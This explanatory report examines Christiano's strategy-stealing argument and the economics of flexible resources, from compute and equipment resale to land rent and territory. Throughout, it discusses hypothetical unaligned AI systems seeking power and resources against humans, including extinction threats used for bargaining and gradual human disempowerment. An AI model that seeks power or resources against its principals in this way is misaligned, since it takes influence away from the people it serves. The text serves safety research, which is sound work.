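# Flexible resources and influence in the strategy-stealing argument

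## The strategy-stealing argument and what it assumes about influence

The strategy-stealing argument in AI safety research is about who will shape the long-run future once powerful AI systems exist and some of them pursue goals that people do not share. Its conclusion is that people who hold most of the world's resources, and whose own AI systems do what they want, can match whatever a rival does to gain ground, and so keep roughly the share they began with. The usual statement of it is Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), an essay on the Alignment Forum, where AI safety researchers publish and discuss their work. Christiano relied on a theorem in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* about a simple kind of game.

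The name comes from an older argument about the board game Hex. In the 1940s John Nash showed that the second player can't have a winning strategy. If she had one, the first player could open with any move, since an extra move never hurts in Hex, and then follow her strategy himself. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.

Christiano starts from a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of the resources and humans control the other 99%. He wants to conclude that at least 99% of the universe's resources will go, in expectation, to things that humans like. So he divides the humans into 99 groups, each holding as much as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry no group should end up with less than the AI, and the 99 groups together should end up with 99% of the influence.

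The argument depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, Christiano's name for the claim that whatever strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous one that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. He calls influence "flexible" if "humans can decide later what to do with that influence". This matters because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run. An AI system that wants a universe full of paperclips can start making them today, but humans who copied it exactly would get paperclips too. Copying helps them only if they can use the gains for something else and decide later what that is. In the discussion under the essay, Christiano described the assumption as the claim that people can translate a good plan for a particular long-term impact into a plan for gaining influence that they have not yet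 committed to any purpose.

The humans also need AI systems that are about as capable as the rival and intent-aligned with them. An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal (the person or group it acts for) wants. Christiano argues that the system need not know the principal's final values, as long as it pursues the kinds of resources its user thinks valuable without causing harm the user would consider serious. The argument fails if people cannot build such systems. If every smart AI inevitably wanted paperclips, building a smart AI would be an excellent strategy for someone who wants paperclips, and nobody else could steal it. Christiano lists this first among eleven ways the assumption could fail and thinks it is the most important. The argument is therefore about a world in which people can align their AI systems but still have to compete with some unaligned ones.

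### Taylor's theorem

In Taylor's game, each of $n$ players submits an action without knowing $X$, some fact about the world. The actions and $X$ together determine each player's share. Shares are non-negative and add up to one, so the game is unit-sum, and one player's gain is another's loss. Taylor also requires the game to be symmetric. If players swap actions, they swap shares, so a player's share depends on its own action and the others' actions, not on which player it is.

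Each player belongs to exactly one coalition. A coalition's policy is a probability distribution over its members' joint actions, so members can correlate their random choices.

Her Theorem 2 is the one that Christiano needs. Suppose a coalition contains at least a fraction $\frac{k-1}{k}$ of the players, for some whole number $k$ greater than 1. Then, given the policies of everybody else, it has a policy that brings it at least $\frac{k-1}{k}$ of the shares in expectation, whatever $X$ turns out to be. The proof is short:

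1. Treat the rivals as a single coalition with $m$ members.
2. Divide the majority into $k-1$ groups of $m$ players each. Any players left over may do what they like.
3. Let each group draw its actions from the rival's own policy, independently of the other groups.
4. There are now $k$ groups of the same size, counting the rival, and all of them follow the same policy. By symmetry they all expect the same number of shares, and this holds for every value of $X$.
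5. These $k$ equal amounts cannot add up to more than one, so the rival expects at most $\frac{1}{k}$. The majority gets the rest.

To apply this to Christiano's case, imagine a hundred players, one for each percent of the world's resources. With 99 against 1, the majority fits in 99 copies of the rival, $k$ is 100, and the guarantee is 99%. With 60 against 40 things go less well. One copy of the rival uses up 40 of the 60 players, a second copy would need 40 more, and only 20 remain. So $k$ is 2 and the majority can count on no more than 50%. In general, if $q$ full copies fit, the guarantee is $\frac{q}{q+1}$:

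| Majority against rival | Full copies that fit | Majority's guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 99 | 99% |
| 97 to 3 | 32 | 97.0% |
| 80 to 20 | 4 | 80% |
| 70 to 30 | 2 | 66.7% |
| 60 to 40 | 1 | 50% |
| 51 to 49 | 1 | 50% |

The rounding hardly matters against a small rival, but against a large one it can remove a good part of the majority's lead, and a cleverer proof would not prevent this. A commenter on Taylor's post at first took the theorem to mean only that a majority never loses ground, and Taylor agreed that it guarantees only a share in proportion to size. The commenter then found games in which a majority does lose ground, with a coalition of nearly two thirds of the players unable to get more than half.

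In a game with five players, each picks red or blue, and the players who picked the less popular colour divide everything equally while the rest get nothing. (If all five pick the same colour, each gets a fifth.) Two of the players are allies, and one picks red while the other picks blue. If the other three all pick blue, the ally who picked red gets everything. If they split two and one, the less popular colour has one ally and one of the other three, so each side gets half. The three therefore get at most 50% of the total, although they are 60% of the players.

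Taylor's Theorem 1 concerns games at the other extreme, in which a majority can take almost everything. Players choose among $k$ actions, and those who chose the most popular one split all the shares equally. A majority coalition can pick an action at random and have every member choose it, so that action always wins. Each outsider has a 1 in $k$ chance of choosing the same action, and gets at most $\frac{2}{n}$ of the shares if they do. Since there are at most $\frac{n}{2}$ outsiders, together they can expect at most $\frac{1}{k}$ of the shares. With a thousand actions, the majority can expect at least 99.9%. Taylor concluded that no strategy can guarantee a minority a worthwhile share in every symmetric game, so she looked for general guarantees only for majorities.

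The majority's strategy in that game works only if the majority keeps secret which action it has drawn. A minority that learned the action would join in, and Taylor thought it easier for a small coalition to spy on a large one than the reverse. The copying policy of Theorem 2 is less vulnerable to spying because it requires shared randomness only within groups the size of the rival, which the rival itself also manages.

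### What copying a strategy means

Taylor saw a harder problem in her own result. To copy a rival's strategy, the majority must know something about that strategy and be able to carry it out from its own position. In the real world, the action that gains resources depends on facts about the actor, such as its location, but in the game everyone chooses from the same menu of actions regardless of context. For example, "dig here" is a good policy for an actor standing on copper, but not for one standing elsewhere. Taylor proposed reading the actions on the menu as "ways of turning one's context into a resource-gathering strategy". She added that it is not obvious how to read another agent's policy this way in order to copy it, and left the question for further thought.

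Christiano has an answer to part of this. Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to the forum, asked him what would happen if the unaligned AI followed a long-term strategy that the aligned AI could not observe, or that its human users could not understand. Christiano replied that he imagined the aligned AI using whatever procedure the unaligned AI had used to find its strategy, rather than watching and copying it. On this view, even an aligned AI that understood nothing about its user should do at least as well as one that looked for a strategy useful for many different long-term goals. Wei Dai suggested the name "strategy matching" instead, which is probably better for this version of the idea.

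The change solves the problem of secrecy, since a majority that can plan as well as its rival doesn't need to know the rival's plans. Wei Dai doubted that the majority could plan as well if its AI relied on human users to judge which resources were worth having. The change does less to solve the problem of context. In Taylor's proof, the majority's groups get the same return as the rival because they draw from the same policy in a symmetric game. In Christiano's version, they are equally skilled at finding policies, but two equally skilled planners can still face very different opportunities. Whether the 99 groups find plans as good as the AI's then depends on what each side starts with.

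Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true, and he grants that there is no clean argument for it. He concludes that it is "a good enough approximation that we can basically act as if it's true", and that one can then study the risk from each way it might fail. Of the 23 forum readers who recorded a probability that this conclusion is right, 18 put it below 50%. The answers ranged from 5% to 75%, with a median of 28%. These readers chose to respond, so their answers are little evidence of whether he is right, but his conclusion clearly did not persuade most of them, though they were among the people most familiar with the idea.

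Christiano also pointed out that a large majority has options besides copying, because it can stop a minority from doing something bad. That may well be true, but it is a separate argument that assumes more coordination. The majority has to act together, whereas copying requires coordination only within groups the size of the rival.

### From resources to influence

Getting from Taylor's game to Christiano's 99% takes five premises:

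1. People can measure each side's starting share.
2. A group can copy whatever strategy works for a rival of its own size.
3. Players are interchangeable: the same action brings the same return whoever takes it.
4. The total that the players divide is constant.
5. A share of resources yields a like share of influence over outcomes.

Taylor's definitions supply all of these except the link between resources and influence. She specifies the number of players, gives them all the same set of actions, and assumes symmetry and a constant total. The result is a set of numbers called shares, but the mathematics does not specify what they are shares of.

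Outside the game, influence is hard even to measure. Taylor had raised this difficulty in an earlier post, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*, which discusses how an AI system might gain things that are useful for almost any goal, such as money. She imagined that in ten years the sun will turn either green or blue, and that people disagree about which. Some buy solar panels that absorb green light, and others buy panels that absorb blue. A single number can't describe how much power each person has, because the amount depends on which color the sun turns.

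Her solution was for the AI to buy panels in the same proportions as everyone else. If 60% of all the panels that people buy absorb green, the AI puts 60% of its user's panel budget into green and 40% into blue, and the user then produces the same percentage of the world's energy in either future. This is a neat solution that doesn't need the single number, but it requires both kinds of panel to be for sale to anyone with a budget. It is unclear how an AI would match other people's choices for a kind of power that has no market.

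Humans want things besides influence, which conflicts with the premise that players are interchangeable. In Christiano's example, the AI spends all of its 1% of the resources on influencing the future, while humans spend only a tenth of their 99%. The AI then accounts for about 10% of the effort and might end up with about 10% of the influence. He regards this as a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic dynamics and that a majority might reverse, for example by taxing savers. He worries somewhat more about scruples over how to acquire resources, since an agent without them could gain influence faster unless the majority agreed to crush it.

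The one-time reading looks optimistic in light of the formal model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), where an aligned AI gives humans resources that a misaligned one keeps for its own goal. If AI systems grow in proportion to what they keep, aligned AIs are handicapped in every round of growth, and the human share falls to a baseline level or below it as soon as any AI with resources is insufficiently aligned. Sanctions can prevent this. A population of aligned AIs is stable in the model exactly when the expected penalty for misalignment is at least as large as the share that aligned AIs leave to humans. This penalty resembles Christiano's tax, except that the majority has to keep imposing it. The result is only as credible as the growth rule, which the model assumes. In a talk on whether good values can compete in the long run, Joe Carlsmith raised the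 related worry that, even with technical alignment solved, they may lose to "locust-like" value systems that maximise growth and power for their own sake.

In the same model, if an AI depends on an input that it can buy from any of several identical human groups, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal, because the others can undercut it. Taylor's players never trade, so being identical doesn't weaken them. Ninety-nine identical human groups that had to bargain with the AI separately would be in a weaker position than one group that the AI could not replace.

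Coordination can break the symmetry too. Christiano considers unaligned AIs whose goals are easy to state and reason about, so they can agree on an explicit compromise and work as one efficient coalition. Humans who want to keep their options open may be unable to form 99 other equally efficient coalitions. He thinks humans have decent remedies, such as lotteries that concentrate influence in one winner, or votes that can overrule certain uses of jointly held resources.

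Christiano uses astronomy to argue that the total to be divided is constant. What the future can contain depends mostly on distant stars that nobody can yet affect. Human decisions might shift space colonisation by decades, but astronomical events take millions of millennia, so the decisions that matter are mostly about who gets how much. Extinction is the large exception, and a minority can use the threat of it to bargain. In Christiano's example, 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, and the 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get an even split. The majority cannot copy that threat because it does not want the world destroyed. Lukas Finnveden, sorting the eleven failures in a comment under Christiano's essay, added a version that involves no threat. Small groups have less reason to contribute to public goods such as a lower risk of extinction, yet they benefit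 just as much when large groups contribute, so they may gain share by holding back.

The link between resources and influence entered the argument through a change of wording. Christiano's opening case is about who controls the world's resources now and what the universe's resources are eventually used for. In the next step, the 99 groups acquire "influence" and end up with 99% of it. His statement of the assumption then has humans capturing flexible influence over the future. A little later he writes of agents who control "resources and other forms of influence", which makes resources one kind of influence among several. Taylor's earlier post has a similar passage, in which money is an example of power and humans' percentage of power at the time of space colonisation becomes, roughly, their percentage of the cosmos.

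Using "resources" and "influence" interchangeably does no harm when the resource is money. Christiano notes that an aligned AI can do exactly what an unaligned one does and have the proceeds paid into a different bank account, and he thinks the same is true of most ways of gathering resources. He concedes that some strategies don't involve gathering resources, such as manoeuvres in a parliament with obscure rules. Wei Dai asked him whether "resources" included control of strategic locations, technologies with long lead times, and reputations. Christiano did not dispute the list, and answered that if the user expects the resources other agents are gathering to be more useful, the user's AI should gather those instead. This is sound advice for anything an AI can gather, but that may not include a reputation or a location that somebody else already occupies. It is also unclear what 99% of the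 influence would mean for a result that applies to everyone at once, such as a law or a border.

People could also lose influence without losing a contest. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how incremental AI development could slowly erode human influence over systems that societies depend on, such as the economy, the state and culture, as AI replaces human participation. Present trends and incentives could be enough to cause this, without a sudden leap in capability or openly hostile AI. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, contrasts them with the older picture in which AI systems rapidly seize control. Strategy-stealing fits the older picture better, because there humans have a rival whose moves they can match. In the gradual case, people might still legally own 99% of everything while their influence over what happens shrinks,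 and researchers disagree about whether ownership would be enough to prevent this.

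## What makes a resource flexible: money, compute, energy and matter

Christiano defines flexible influence by what its holder can do with it later, but neither he nor Taylor defines a flexible resource. The six tests below are this report's synthesis. Each test checks for a property that a step in the strategy-stealing argument requires.

1. The resource serves many goals. People who don't yet know what they want need assets that will still be useful once they find out.
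2. It divides. Christiano splits the human majority into 99 groups, so their assets have to split too.
3. It transfers. An AI system that gathers assets for its user must be able to hand them over, and a group with the wrong assets must be able to swap them.
4. It adds up. Two holdings together are worth about as much as the two apart. Otherwise "99% of the resources" is not a clear quantity.
5. It keeps. Someone who will decide in fifty years must still have it in fifty years.
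6. It excludes others. If my use of something leaves just as much for you, then holding more of it gives me no advantage over you.

These are matters of degree, and the same property can help a resource pass one test and make it fail another. For example, computer files are easy to transfer because copying them takes almost no effort, but this also makes it hard to keep other people from having them.

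### Measuring usefulness for many goals

Economists and computer scientists have worked out the first test most fully. In 1979 the economist David Kreps described what he called preference for flexibility. He considered a person who chooses a menu now and an item from it later. Someone unsure what they will feel like eating may prefer a menu with both steak and fish to a menu with only one of them, although they will eat only one dish. Kreps showed that if such preferences meet a few consistency conditions, the person behaves as if they had a list of possible future tastes and valued a menu by adding up the value of its best item for each taste.

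Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, built a measure of much the same shape for AI agents. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, and its actions affect which state comes next. A goal is a reward function $R$, which assigns a number to every state. The agent collects the reward of each state it visits, and a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total that the agent can expect if it starts in state $s$. The measure, which they write as POWER, averages this over goals drawn from some distribution $D$:

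$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

The subtraction removes the reward for the agent's current state, since the agent can't control it. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, because the total tends to grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent stands at a junction. It can move to any of three outcomes, and then it must stay there for good. Each outcome's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Whatever the goal turns out to be, the agent goes to the outcome with the highest reward, $m$, and collects it at every step from then on. So:

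$$V^*_R(s,\gamma)=R(s)+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,m$$

When this is substituted into the definition, everything cancels except the average of $m$. For $n$ such outcomes this average is $\frac{n}{n+1}$, so the junction scores $\frac{3}{4}$. An agent in a dead end can only stay where it is, so it scores $\frac{1}{2}$.

The score depends on which goals go into the average. If the only possible goal is to be in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues deal with this by shuffling the rewards among the states. If each goal rewards only one final outcome, the dead end and the three outcomes beyond the junction give four possible goals, and the junction is the better place to be for three of them. Their general result covers any state whose options include a copy of another state's options. For any starting distribution of goals, at least as many shuffled versions favour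 the state with more options as favour the other.

This result counts every shuffled version equally. But the goals that people actually have, or give to machines, may be clustered, and the paper acknowledges in a footnote that some versions may be more likely than others.

POWER is also a poor measure of an agent's share. If the junction led to 99 outcomes, it would score 0.99, so an agent there would have 99 times as many options as an agent in the dead end but slightly less than twice the POWER. The measure describes a single agent, and Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes it away from others. POWER is a good way to make "useful for many goals" precise, but it cannot measure the 99% share that Christiano's argument needs.

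Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, distinguish this kind of usefulness from a similar one. An agent has "goal agnostic power" if an observer who doesn't know what it wants would still judge it well placed to get it, which is close to what POWER measures. It has "goal robust power" if it can reach its own fixed goal in spite of surprises. In their example, two people are taking a bus to the airport, and one of them has the money for a taxi if the bus breaks down. The money gives her goal robust power because it provides a second way to the airport, and it would do so even if it were useless for other goals.

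An unaligned AI that knows what it wants can concentrate on goal robust power, but humans who have not decided what they want need goal agnostic power as well. The same asset may also be worth more to one side than to the other. Levinstein and Rushing point out that money is not especially useful to someone who wants to become a Catholic monk, and a car is much more useful to a commuter who can drive. The car example matters for copying a strategy because it shows that two groups with the same goal can get different amounts of use from the same resource if their abilities differ.

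### Four resources and six tests

Money, compute (the capacity to run computations), energy and matter are the usual candidates for flexible resources. None passes all six tests without qualification.

| | Money | Compute | Energy | Matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves many goals | Whatever is for sale | Whatever software can do | Nearly anything physical | Depends on the material and its form |
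| Divides | Almost perfectly | By the chip or by the hour | Almost perfectly | Well, until someone builds with it |
| Transfers | In seconds, if banks cooperate | By remote access | By wire, or as fuel | By transport |
| Adds up | Until large purchases move prices | If fast links connect the chips | Yes, once captured | Within one material |
| Keeps | Less inflation | Badly | Well as fuel, badly as electricity | Usually very well |
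| Excludes others | By law | Yes, for the hardware | Yes, once captured | Yes, if someone guards it |

Money is a claim on things other people have, and it is worth something only as long as they accept it. It can buy only what is for sale, though to an individual it still looks like the best of the four resources. Someone with a bank balance also relies on the bank to honour it, on courts to enforce it and on the currency's issuer not to print too much.

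Money is also less flexible for a group that holds most of it than for one person. A person with 1% more money can buy about 1% more of most things. This does not hold for a majority with 99% of the world's money, because most of the sellers belong to the majority too, and its money is largely claims that its members have on each other. How much its money helps against a rival depends on whether the rival will sell. If an unaligned AI owned the only factory for some essential part and had no use for money, the majority could not buy any of the factory's output.

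Even when money serves a goal, getting it may not be worth the trouble. Levinstein and Rushing imagine a great mathematician who wants to spend her life proving theorems. She would cross the street for an extra $10 million, but she may not be willing to spend a large part of her life getting rich. So not every group would necessarily want to copy a strategy that earns a lot.

Compute is less general than money today, though it becomes more general as AI systems learn to do more. Owners can easily rent it out by the hour, even to customers on another continent. But a chip produces nothing without electricity, cooling and software, and its owner may need official permission to build a data centre and connect it to the grid. A rival who controls any of these can therefore stop the owner from using the compute.

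A large holding of chips can also be worth more than the sum of its parts. Training one large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results continually, so the same number scattered around the world with slow connections can do much less. If 99 groups each took an equal share of one big cluster, each might lose the ability to train the large models that made the cluster valuable. They could take turns using the whole cluster, but that requires the sort of coordination that the copying argument was supposed to avoid.

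Compute does worst on the fifth test, keeping. Nobody can save idle chip-hours for later, and the chips themselves lose value as newer ones do more with the same electricity. An owner who wants to wait has to turn compute into something that lasts, such as a trained AI model, which is a file and can last for as long as someone looks after it. But a thief can copy that file, which is a problem under the sixth test.

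A long-term planner may do better to look after the source of compute than to hold the chips. Levinstein and Rushing consider an AI whose only goal is to calculate more digits of π. They suggest that it might want a healthy economy that can produce the materials, improve the designs and survive environmental damage, rather than follow the obvious plan of seizing silicon production and chip factories. This is plausible, and it makes "controlling a share of compute" harder to define, because the AI would rely largely on an economy that others run.

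Energy and matter are more basic than money or compute, since every physical activity uses both. A joule is also the same whoever uses it. But sunlight falling on a desert is useless to its owner without panels to capture it and wires or batteries to carry the energy elsewhere. Fuel keeps well, but a power grid has to match supply to demand from moment to moment, and storing electricity costs money. If two groups have equal sunlight, the one with more equipment has more usable energy.

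Matter is easier to store than anything else in the table, but it is also the least interchangeable. A tonne of iron is no substitute for a tonne of lithium, and a material's location can matter as much as its chemistry. Levinstein and Rushing note that control of one of Jupiter's moons might be crucial for some goals but would not decide humanity's fate, whereas control of all the iron on Earth would. So when Christiano talks about shares of the universe's resources, he is adding up things that differ a good deal in present usefulness. That may be reasonable over millions of years, when there is time to move and rework nearly everything, but it is much less reasonable during the decades in which people and AI systems would be competing to get started.

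### What specialised equipment fetches

Raw steel can become part of a ship or a bridge. Once it is a machine for cutting aircraft wings, it has far fewer uses, and an owner who wants to put its value to another use has to sell it. In *Displaced Capital*, Ramey and Shapiro (2001) measured what owners lose in such a sale. They studied three large aerospace plants in southern California whose owners decided to close them in the 1990s, after the end of the Cold War cut military orders. The plants sold more than 20,000 lots for a total of $18.7 million. Ramey and Shapiro estimated the loss using 127 of the more valuable lots, all from one plant, for which they knew what the company had originally paid.

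They first adjusted each original price for later changes in equipment prices and for wear with age. This gave the replacement cost $K$, roughly what equivalent equipment of the same age ought to be worth. They then estimated a discount $\alpha$ for each type of equipment. Leaving out a small constant and a correction for rebuilt machines, their model is:

$$\text{sale price}=(1-\alpha)\,K$$

The equipment sold for an average of 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost. The discount was 42% for forklifts, the least specialised items in the group, and about 63% for machine tools. It was 84% for profilers, which are machines at least 75 feet long that carry sections of wing or fuselage to the cutter. By these estimates, a company that bought a new machine tool for $100,000 and resold it at once would get about $38,000.

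Much of the loss came from features that the next owner could not use. One company outside the industry bought a low-speed wind tunnel that could produce winds of 270 miles per hour. It rented the tunnel to architects and bicycle helmet designers, most of whom needed only a fraction of that speed. Other aerospace firms valued such features and paid about 40% more than outsiders for comparable equipment. But they bought only about a quarter of the equipment sold, by value, so most of it left the industry.

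Waiting also helped sellers get better prices. Ramey and Shapiro based the estimates on a plant whose owner had plenty of cash and spent four months selling equipment privately before holding an auction. Prices in the private sale were about 55% higher than at the auction, partly because more of the buyers were aerospace firms. A second plant, owned by a heavily indebted company, went straight to auction.

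These figures measure the seller's loss, which is larger than the loss to the world, because a workshop that buys a good lathe for a third of its cost can still use it. The most likely buyers were also cutting back at the time, which may have lowered prices. At Ramey and Shapiro's request, another economist fitted a similar equation to 391 sales of used aircraft from years when airlines were expanding, and found no significant discount. On the other hand, an auction expert told Ramey and Shapiro that aerospace equipment was unusually easy to sell to other industries, rating it 10 on a scale where steel-making equipment got a 2.

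More recent data suggest that aerospace was not unusual. *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms* (Kermani and Ma, 2023) reports that the fixed assets of the average industry would bring 35% of their net book value in a liquidation. Mobility, durability and customisation explain much of the difference in how well assets hold their value. Net book value is an accounting figure, so the 35% is not directly comparable with the 28 cents, but both figures suggest that fixed assets lose much of their value when sold off.

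It is less clear how well intangible assets such as software and patents keep their value when sold. Kermani and Ma found that their average recovery rates were about as high as those for fixed assets. In *Intangible Asset Specificity*, Payne-Mann and Sloan (2026) attribute the high rates to how the earlier figures count sale proceeds from assets that are not on the balance sheet. Their objection does not affect the result for fixed assets, but it makes it unwise to assume that a company's wealth becomes more flexible as more of it consists of software.

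For strategy-stealing, the state of the market matters more than the exact discount. A rival with 1% of the world's equipment can sell it to the owners of the other 99%. If the majority tried to sell most of its equipment at once, it would face the same problem as the aerospace firms, or a worse one, because almost every potential buyer would be selling too. The majority could still put its machines to new work without selling them, but it would lose the value of their specialised features. Conversion is therefore harder for 99 groups acting at once than for one group acting alone, even if all hundred start with identical assets.

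People can pay in advance to avoid some of this loss. At a car assembly plant, Ramey and Shapiro learned that the company had paid an extra 10 or 15% for machine tools it could easily reconfigure. At 15%, a budget that would buy 100 ordinary machines buys 87 flexible ones. An AI that is sure it wants paperclips can buy more ordinary machines, although it too will want some protection against surprises. Humans who want to decide their goals later would have to pay extra for flexibility more often, so they could not just copy the AI's purchases.

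### Equal usefulness for all values

A resource can be useful for many goals but much more useful for some than for others. This would be a problem for strategy-stealing even if every human group began with the same amount, because the groups whose goals it suited best would gain an advantage. Averages across goals, such as POWER, do not show these differences.

Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, states this demand for AI systems. He calls an optimisation procedure value-neutral, relative to a set of goals, if it does not tend to advantage some of those goals over the rest. If everyone gets access to a value-neutral procedure, the division of resources among the goals should stay as it was.

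To measure this, he compares what happens under each goal $U$ when the procedure $f$ works for it with what happens when nobody does anything. If $V_U$ is the expected value by the standards of goal $U$, in units that are comparable across goals, the measure is the standard deviation of the gains:

$$N(f)=\operatorname{sd}_{U}\left[V_U(f(U))-V_U(\text{do nothing})\right]$$

A low number means all the goals benefit about equally. Imagine three groups with different goals that each have 10 units of wealth and use the same AI system. If each gains 10 units, the standard deviation is zero and each group still has a third of the total. If they gain 20, 8 and 2, the average gain is still 10, but the standard deviation is about 7.5 and their shares become 50%, 30% and 20%, even though no group stole from another.

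The formula does not quite match the definition when groups start out unequal. If one group has 90 units, another has 10, and each gains 10, the standard deviation is zero, but the smaller group's share rises from 10% to about 17%. Shares stay fixed only if each group gains in proportion to what it already has. Hubinger meant the formula as a starting point for further work, so this mismatch is a reason to improve it rather than drop the idea.

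Commenters under the post raised more basic problems. One pointed out that some goals are hopeless. No procedure helps much with building perpetual motion machines, while many help with making paperclips, so any procedure will look biased if it is judged on a set that contains both goals. Rescaling the gains might fix this. Another commenter doubted that an AI system's way of optimising can be cleanly separated from its goal, or that "value-neutral" means much apart from the environment in which the system acts. Whether a resource is value-neutral also seems to depend on the environment. Cheap compute favours goals whose success a computer can check, and it would favour them less if there were better ways to judge success at other goals.

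In the same discussion, Hubinger acknowledged that he had been switching between two meanings of strategy-stealing. The first is about whether a person's AI can match the strategies of all the other agents in the world. The second is about whether copies of a single AI system, serving many different values, would favour some of those values over others. He expected most early systems of human-level generality to have similar alignment properties, because copying an existing design is easier than inventing a new one. In that case, the two questions are nearly equivalent. Their answers can still differ, since humans might keep pace with every unaligned AI while their own systems shift resources towards whichever human values are easiest to specify.

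Finnveden's comment under Christiano's essay helps show where such a bias could come from. He sorted most of Christiano's eleven possible failures into three groups. In the first, Taylor's assumption of a constant total fails in the real world, as with threats and public goods. In the second, people spend resources on things other than long-term influence, such as staying alive, or staying sane while keeping in touch with the world. In the third, which bears most on flexibility, some goals make flexible influence easier to gather.

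He gave several reasons why that could happen. AI systems and institutions are easier to build for goals whose achievement people can check. Simple goals are easier to coordinate around. Some values require living humans who will eventually decide how to spend the resources, so their supporters must keep those humans alive and sane, while an AI built to make paperclips doesn't have to. As long as humans are an important part of the strategic environment, values that are easy to argue for have an advantage.

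The six tests would not detect any of these differences, because the differences concern the owner's goals and not the resource itself. A dollar can be equally useful to two groups even if one of them finds dollars easier to earn. Suppose each group starts with half the money, and one group's holdings grow by 5% a year because it can safely hand more of its business to AI systems, while the other's grow by 4%. After a century, the faster-growing group has about 72% of the money, even though every dollar has been perfectly flexible throughout.

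## Land: private property, location and territory

The value of land depends more on its location than the value of money or energy does. People who write about strategy-stealing still count land among the resources that the two sides divide. A commenter on *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021), a post about the different ways people use the term, restated Christiano's argument as it applies to a world in which each side controls half of the relevant resources, and gave computers, land and minerals as examples. The commenter found the reasoning plausible but thought its underlying assumption was more or less false, for reasons unrelated to land.

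Land easily passes some of the six tests for a flexible resource. It lasts for centuries, and its owner can usually exclude other people from it. But nobody can move it to where it would be more useful, and acreage is a poor measure of combined holdings. Someone with a thousand acres of Nevada desert and a thousand acres of central Tokyo has two thousand acres, but you can infer almost nothing from that total about what the owner can do.

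"Land" can mean a title, a location or territory. A title is a legal right to use a piece of land, keep others off it and sell it. A location is where the land lies, including its neighbours and its connections to roads, water and power. Territory is jurisdiction over a place, meaning the power to make its laws, collect its taxes and decide who may own land there. A company that buys a warehouse beside a harbour gets a title and a location but not the territory, so it must still pay whatever property tax the local government sets.

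Land titles are easy to convert into money where courts and land registries work, because an owner can sell within months or borrow against the land and keep it. A good location brings a higher price, but only from buyers who want that place. A field next to an electrical substation may be worth several times as much as ordinary farmland to a company building a data centre, but most of that premium disappears if the company changes its plans. Territory can hardly be converted into money at all, because there is no regular market in it and the officials who exercise jurisdiction over it do not own it.

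### Why nobody can copy a location

Suppose two groups own the same amount of land and have equally capable AI systems, but one group's land includes the only deep harbour on the coast. The other group may know exactly how to run a port and still be unable to do it, because they cannot both own the harbour. Good planning can find a use for an inland field, but it can't change the field's location. Taylor's caveat in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, that the right action depends on where the actor is, therefore applies here.

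The economist David Ricardo worked out in 1817 how much such a disadvantage costs. He imagined three grades of land that yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn (an old measure of grain) for the same labour and capital. While there is plenty of the best land, nobody pays rent for it. Once people also need the second grade, a farmer keeps 90 quarters whether he works that land rent-free or pays 10 quarters to use the best, so the owners of the best land can charge 10. When people need the third grade too, the rent on the best land rises to 20.

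A group with only the worst of these plots could copy every technique its neighbour uses on the best one and still grow 20 quarters less each season. If it rented the best plot instead, it would pay 20 quarters in rent and still end up with 80.

This need not hurt the human majority as a whole, which owns most of the good sites today. But a group's return depends on which 1% of the land it has, so some of Christiano's 99 groups would do better than the AI and others worse, even if all of them planned equally well.

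Henry George, an American journalist and economist, argued in *Progress and Poverty* (1879) that the value of a site comes largely from the community around it. The owner of an empty plot in a growing town can do nothing for ten years and end up much richer, because other people have built shops and roads. George thought this unfair and proposed to tax the rent away. But the effect seems good for a human majority worried about falling behind, because if AI systems made the economy much larger, people who owned the sites that industry needed would share in the gains without having to compete.

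An owner can also profit by refusing to sell at first. Suppose a developer wants to build a port that needs ten adjoining plots. Each plot is worth $1 million to its present owner, and the whole site would be worth $30 million as a port. At $2 million a plot, everyone would gain. But once nine owners have sold at that price, the developer would pay up to $21 million for the last plot, because buying it would turn land that could be resold for $9 million into a site worth $30 million. If all ten owners anticipate this and each demands $4 million, the land would cost $40 million and nobody would build the port.

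Developers deal with hold-outs by buying in secret, signing contracts that take effect only if every owner signs, or having a second site in mind. Governments can force a sale at a price a court considers fair, but this is a power over territory, and developers don't get it by buying titles.

A group with 1% of the world's land could have much more than 1% of the influence over what gets built, if its plots were in the right places. The majority couldn't respond by buying the same plots. It could buy other plots and use them to block the group's projects, but that wouldn't help either side build something like a port. Forcing the group to sell would work better, although the majority would have to act together through a government to do so.

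### Whether money buys territory

Money can buy territory, as when the United States bought Alaska from Russia in 1867 for $7.2 million, about two cents an acre. But Russia wanted to sell, partly because it feared losing the colony to Britain in a war, and the Tsar did not have to ask the people who lived there. The purchase also left open who owned the land. In 1971 Congress settled Alaska Natives' land claims for about 44 million acres and $962.5 million, more than 130 times the original price without adjusting for inflation.

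William Seward, the secretary of state who arranged the Alaska purchase, also looked into acquiring Greenland and Iceland in 1867, according to The Indian Express' *Trump says US has 'permanent control' over Greenland security* (2026), but the United States never made a formal claim. In 1946 the Truman administration offered Denmark $100 million in gold for Greenland. Denmark declined, although it had sold the United States what are now the U.S. Virgin Islands for $25 million in 1917.

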